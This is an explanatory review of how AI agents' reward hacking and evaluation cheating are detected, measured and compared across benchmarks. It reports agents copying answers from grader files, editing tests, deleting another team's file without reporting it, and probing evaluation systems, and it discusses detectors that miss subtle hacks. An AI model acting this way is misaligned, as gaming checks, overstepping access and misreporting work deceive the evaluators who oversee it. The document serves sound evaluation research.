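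CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers that flag, for instance, every internet search, and then tightening the rubric. This is because people can discard false alarms but can't correct for a type of cheating that is never flagged to them. Looking at cases where the reviewers disagreed helped CAISI find unclear rules. Giving reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, particularly in security challenges, where the secret string that proves success can be hidden in many ways.

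Hamin and Edelman give the share of logs in which cheating led to a successful solution.

| Benchmark | How the model cheated | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code to fit the tests or disabled checks | 0.2% |
| Cybench, a set of security challenges | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
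| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds because people confirmed the successes that the tool found but did not read all the other logs. The figures also combine models that behaved differently. All the cases of code written to fit the tests came from o4-mini, which did this on 5 of 498 tasks, a rate of 1.0% and five times the figure in the table.

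CAISI reports that failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in its Cybench chart tried at least once to guess the secret string without solving the challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests, which had no effect because the scoring system restores them first.

A later audit, Meerkat, separated cheating by the model from cheating by the software that runs it. The Meerkat team supplied most of the 1,000 Terminal-Bench 2 runs that Harbor, a framework for agent evaluations, offers for testing judges. Of the 1,000 runs, 469 contain cheating by the software, 373 contain reward hacking by the model, 4 contain refusals, and 154 are clean.

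Both kinds of cheating invalidate the score, but different people have to fix them. For example, if the software puts the answer in the model's instructions, the model may do nothing wrong, and a judge that checks only the model's conduct could clear the run. The figures 469 and 373 don't show how often cheating occurs on the benchmark, since a set for testing judges needs plenty of positive cases.

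### When most flags are wrong

A judge's precision falls when hacks are rare, as it does for the detectors of Shihab and colleagues, so even a judge with low error rates can be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are hacks, and the judge finds 90% of the hacks and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. It would flag 18 hacks and 49 other runs, so about 73% of its flags would be wrong.

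| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged runs (27%) are hacks. Using the share of flagged runs as the hack rate would give 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

These invented numbers are close to real ones. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found hacks in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%). If METR's judge had made errors on those runs at the rates given earlier, it would have flagged 15 of the hacks and about 35 other runs, so 30% of its flags would have been correct.

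Benchmarks make detectors' flags look more reliable than they would be where hacks are rare, because about half of the benchmark examples are hacks. Gemini's results in *RH-Detect* imply that about 98% of its flags were correct. If its error rates stayed the same but only 2% of runs contained hacks, 45% of its flags would be correct.

False alarms may also be more common on honest failures than on honest successes. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, one monitor flagged more than half of the honest failures under one prompt. If evaluators test a judge only on hacks and honest successes, the judge's false alarm rate may look much lower than it will be on a benchmark where agents often fail.

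### Correcting a reported hack rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the true hack rate from the share of runs it flagged. Let h be the true hack rate, r the judge's recall, f its false alarm rate and m the share of runs it flags. The flagged runs are the hacks it finds plus its false alarms:

m = r · h + f · (1 − h).

Solving for h gives

h = (m − f) / (r − f).

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends applying this correction, which statisticians developed for medical tests, to judge models' scores.

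The correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate when hacks are rare. If the evaluator assumed a false alarm rate of 4%, the estimated hack rate would be 3.1%, and if they assumed 6%, it would be 0.8%. Any assumed false alarm rate above 6.7% would give a negative hack rate.

Evaluators have to estimate both error rates from human-labelled runs, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over. Suppose people labelled 50 hacks, of which the judge found 45, and 200 non-hacks, of which it flagged 10. The 95% interval from Lee and colleagues' formula runs from 0 to about 5.7%. Most of that width comes from the 200 non-hacks, so labelling more of them would narrow the interval more than labelling more hacks. Even with 2,000 non-hacks, the upper end would be about 4.4%.

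When there are few flags, reading them all is more informative. Checking the 67 flags by hand would confirm 18 hacks, so the rate would be at least 1.8%, a lower bound like CAISI's. Dividing by the recall of 90% gives an estimate of 2.0%, which no longer depends on the false alarm rate and is less sensitive to an error in the recall. Any recall between 80% and 95% would give an estimate between 1.9% and 2.3%.

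Comparing two models requires the judge's error rates on each. Suppose model A is the one in the example, and model B hacks in only 1% of its runs but writes untidy code, which raises the judge's false alarm rate to 8%. Out of 1,000 runs, the judge would flag about 9 hacks and 79 runs without hacks, or 8.8%. Correcting this figure with the judge's error rates on model A gives 4.5%, so model B would appear to hack more than twice as often as model A, although it actually hacks half as often.

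Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data, although the judges were marking answers as correct or incorrect, not looking for hacks. One judge's r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. Reusing one set of error rates for both models produced a high-confidence estimate that favoured the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring r − f for each model before sharing error rates between them. The correction divides by r − f, so a small value magnifies every error in the inputs.

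## Why do studies disagree on whether stronger models hack more?

Some researchers have reported that stronger AI models hack more than weaker ones, others that they hack less, and others that there is no clear trend. Rogero, who reviewed the evidence in September 2026, calls the results mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies counted.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
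|---|---|---|
| SpecBench | Visible score minus held-out score | Smaller gaps in stronger models |
| ImpossibleBench | Passes on tasks that no correct program can pass | Mostly more hacking in stronger models, except Claude models |
| Cursor's audit | Successful runs that retrieved a known fix | Mostly more hacking in stronger models, except GPT models |
| METR's software tasks | Runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of any public model tested with the same agent software |
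| AISI's security tasks | Runs with an attempt to cheat | No clear trend |

METR's result concerns one model, so it is weak evidence of a trend. AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train their models, not just on capability. This would help explain why the exceptions in the ImpossibleBench and Cursor results each involve a single developer's models.

### How the same two models can support opposite findings

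To hack, a model must find a loophole and then use it. Its hack rate over all runs is therefore

hack rate = share of runs in which it finds a loophole × share of those runs in which it uses the loophole.

To hack, a model must be able to find a loophole and willing to use it. The proxy gap also includes honest failures, which depend on neither that ability nor that willingness.

In a hypothetical example, two models each do 100 runs and pass every visible test. Their hacked runs fail all the held-out tests. In honest runs, the weaker model passes 60% of the held-out tests on average and the stronger one passes 95%.

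| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it finds a loophole | 10 | 80 |
| Runs in which it uses the loophole | 6 | 12 |
| Hack rate | 6% | 12% |
| Share of found loopholes that it uses | 60% | 15% |
| Average proxy gap | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The stronger model hacks twice as often because it finds eight times as many loopholes, although it is a quarter as likely to use one it finds. Its gap is much smaller because honest failures add 0.38 to the weaker model's gap and 0.04 to its own. SpecBench's measure resembles the gap in the last row, while an act-based study would report the hacking rate in the third. The fourth row shows how inclined a model is to use the loopholes it finds, but researchers can seldom calculate this because they don't know which loopholes a model noticed and left alone.

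### Thirteen models on tasks they could do honestly

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, published in May 2026, gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as building a data pipeline, searching server logs and speeding up code. Every task could be solved honestly. Software logged each command and file access and used fixed rules to check for six kinds of exploit, including reading leaked answers, changing the scoring code and skipping required steps. The benchmark scored correctness separately on hidden data, so a run could count as both correct and a hack.

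For example, one task asked the agent to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 found an index file that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps, while a legitimate solution takes about eight. The answers were correct, and the run counted as an exploit under the rules. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task legitimately.

The table gives the rates on the standard tasks and on harder variants.

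| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
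| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two most successful models, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, have exploit rates of 0% and 11.8%. The correlation between task success and the standard exploit rate is 0.26 across all 13 models, but 0.61 without the two Claude 4.5 models. The choice of models therefore largely determines whether a study of this size finds a trend.

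The hard variants had more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and extra hidden checks, but the same loopholes. Every model's exploit rate rose. Thaman attributes the rise to models turning to exploits when honest work becomes complicated compared with the shortcut. But longer runs also give a model more chances to hack. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. If the chance of an exploit per call were the same on both, o3's rate would rise from 11.8% to about 21%, close to the actual 19.6%. The same calculation comes within three percentage points of the actual rates for o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and R1-Zero.

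It fails for the models that seemed to hack very rarely. If it held, DeepSeek-V3's rate would have risen from 0.6% to about 1.1%, but it rose to 3.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet jumped similarly. So difficulty itself probably affects how often these models hack. The evidence for the Claude 4.5 models is weaker, because neither model's increase is statistically significant on its own.

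Thaman also joined tasks into chains and found a sharp rise in exploits at length five, where agents first meet a step whose result they can't check themselves. That step is a plausible cause, but each model did only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about 5 exploits in 65 chains.

Thaman describes the benchmark as a measure of propensity, or how inclined a model is to exploit loopholes, but agents had to find the loopholes themselves, so the exploit rates reflect both willingness and ability. The rates also depend on opportunity. Protecting the files and checks that agents could exploit cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%).

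### The effect of training models to reason

Differences in training might explain why equally capable models hack at different rates. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero started from the same pretrained model, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example responses and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, and R1-Zero's was 13.9%. With about 275 scored results per model, those rates correspond to roughly 2 and 38 exploits, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

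The cause is less certain, because R1-Zero also lacked the training on examples that V3 received. Thaman accepts that the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning. Thaman also reports the same gap in all four task families, with V3's rates ranging from 0.4% to 0.8% across them. But a single exploit among a family's 60 steps would be 1.7%, so these rates can't be simple shares of the runs, and they add little to the overall comparison.

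Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested four such pairs of models. They define gaming as an action that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on an evaluation. Their eight settings are

- easy and hard programming problems, each with one wrong test (two settings);
- a data-entry job in which the description of one task is missing;
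- a sales job in which the agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale;
- a customer service job in which the agent should send every customer a link for rating it;
- an email job in which one message suggests replacing the assistant; and
- two sets of multiple-choice questions that promise a high score for a wrong or harmful answer.

In most settings, the rate is the share of runs with a hack. In the customer service job, it is the share of hostile customers who don't get the link minus the share of friendly customers who don't, with negative results set to zero. This measure can reveal selective behaviour across conversations, but it can't be used to identify a hack in any one of them. Because negative results are set to zero, some random variation also counts as hacking. If a model had a 20% chance of leaving out the link for each customer, hostile or friendly, and each group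 had 100 customers, the measure would average about 2%.

In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. On average, the rate rose 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

Some of the increase in hacking on the programming problems probably reflects greater ability. To hack them, a model must pass the wrong test and all the correct ones, so it has to solve most of the problem first. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also saw some earlier models make too little progress on the data-entry job to hack it. The 43% is better evidence of greater willingness, because choosing a high-scoring answer or withholding a link takes little skill. The researchers chose settings that require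 little skill to compare weak and strong models, and they acknowledge that the suite may therefore miss complex exploits.

Letting models reason more had a smaller effect. All six models tested gamed the tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. Two Claude models gamed the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of reasoning.

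The researchers also tried two changes to the instructions. Letting models skip or abandon a task they could not do sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI and xAI models, but had no effect on gaming by the others or slightly increased it. Naming the exploit and forbidding it reduced gaming in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a low rate. Gaming nearly disappeared in the sales job but fell much less in the programming problems.

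### Wording and the example of other agents

Instructions against cheating do not always lower the hack rate. In METR results that Rogero reproduces, models hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% after adding "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt instead asked for only the methods the designer probably intended. All the percentages are multiples of five, so they may come from as few as 20 runs each, which would be too few to show that the second instruction increased hacking.

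Models also respond differently to the same warning. In the security audit by Kouremetis and colleagues, the strictest prompt reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% on average, but four of the 22 models cheated more under it. Which of two models cheats more can therefore depend on the prompt.

Vaid tested how teammates influence cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. The accepted cheat gave them a working exploit and a sign that cheating would succeed, so the 94% figure reflects both their ability and their willingness to cheat.

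Vaid changed only the label on the cheat to separate the effect of seeing it from the effect of seeing it accepted. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labeled "rejected", and nearly all did when it was labeled "accepted", so having an exploit ready to copy was enough for most of them. Many benchmarks test each agent alone, and a low hacking rate there may be weak evidence of how the same model behaves in a team.

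### The newest models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 recent models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

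| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This act-based definition is broader than a rule about inflated scores. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent did free the space, so comparing claimed and actual free space would show no gap.

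Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model could average 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 scenarios. The difference between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large to dismiss this way.

Newer models mostly cheated less here. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash (though Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, so they differ in more than generation). These results are evidence against the idea that hacking must rise with capability, but they can't show whether the newer models found fewer loopholes or used fewer of the ones they found.

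### Which published rates can be compared?

Comparisons between models are most reliable when they use the same tasks, instructions, tools, definition of reward hacking, denominator and detector. The tracker therefore supports comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Grok 4.7, and the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports comparing o3 with Claude Opus 4.5.

Hacking rates from different benchmarks do not form a trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hacking rate of 0% on Thaman's standard tasks. Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, according to METR's results in Rogero's review, and Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs in the tracker. These three figures don't show that Anthropic's models became much worse and then recovered.

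Cheating rates that look comparable can differ in several ways. Kouremetis and colleagues found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, and they contrast this with the 0.3% that NIST reported for the security benchmark Cybench. But NIST's figure is a share of all logs, not just passes. As a share of all runs, the 37.1% falls to 15.4%, still about 50 times NIST's rate. The two audits also covered different models, and NIST counted only cheating that produced the solution. NIST describes its figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

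Models with equal hack rates can also behave very differently. AISI gave a model a security task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A hack rate counts this the same as a search for a published solution.

A model may have a low reported hacking rate because it hacks less or because the evaluator catches less of its hacking. Suppose two models each hack in 10% of runs, but a detector catches 90% of the first model's crude exploits and only 30% of the second model's subtle ones. The reported rates would be 9% and 3%. AISI warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, which could make hacking seem to fall as capability rises.

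A detector can miss many hacks even when a check finds none. Thaman read 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits, but this is still consistent with hacks in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is higher than the standard exploit rates of eight of the 13 models. The sample also pooled the models, so it can't establish that the rules work equally well on each.
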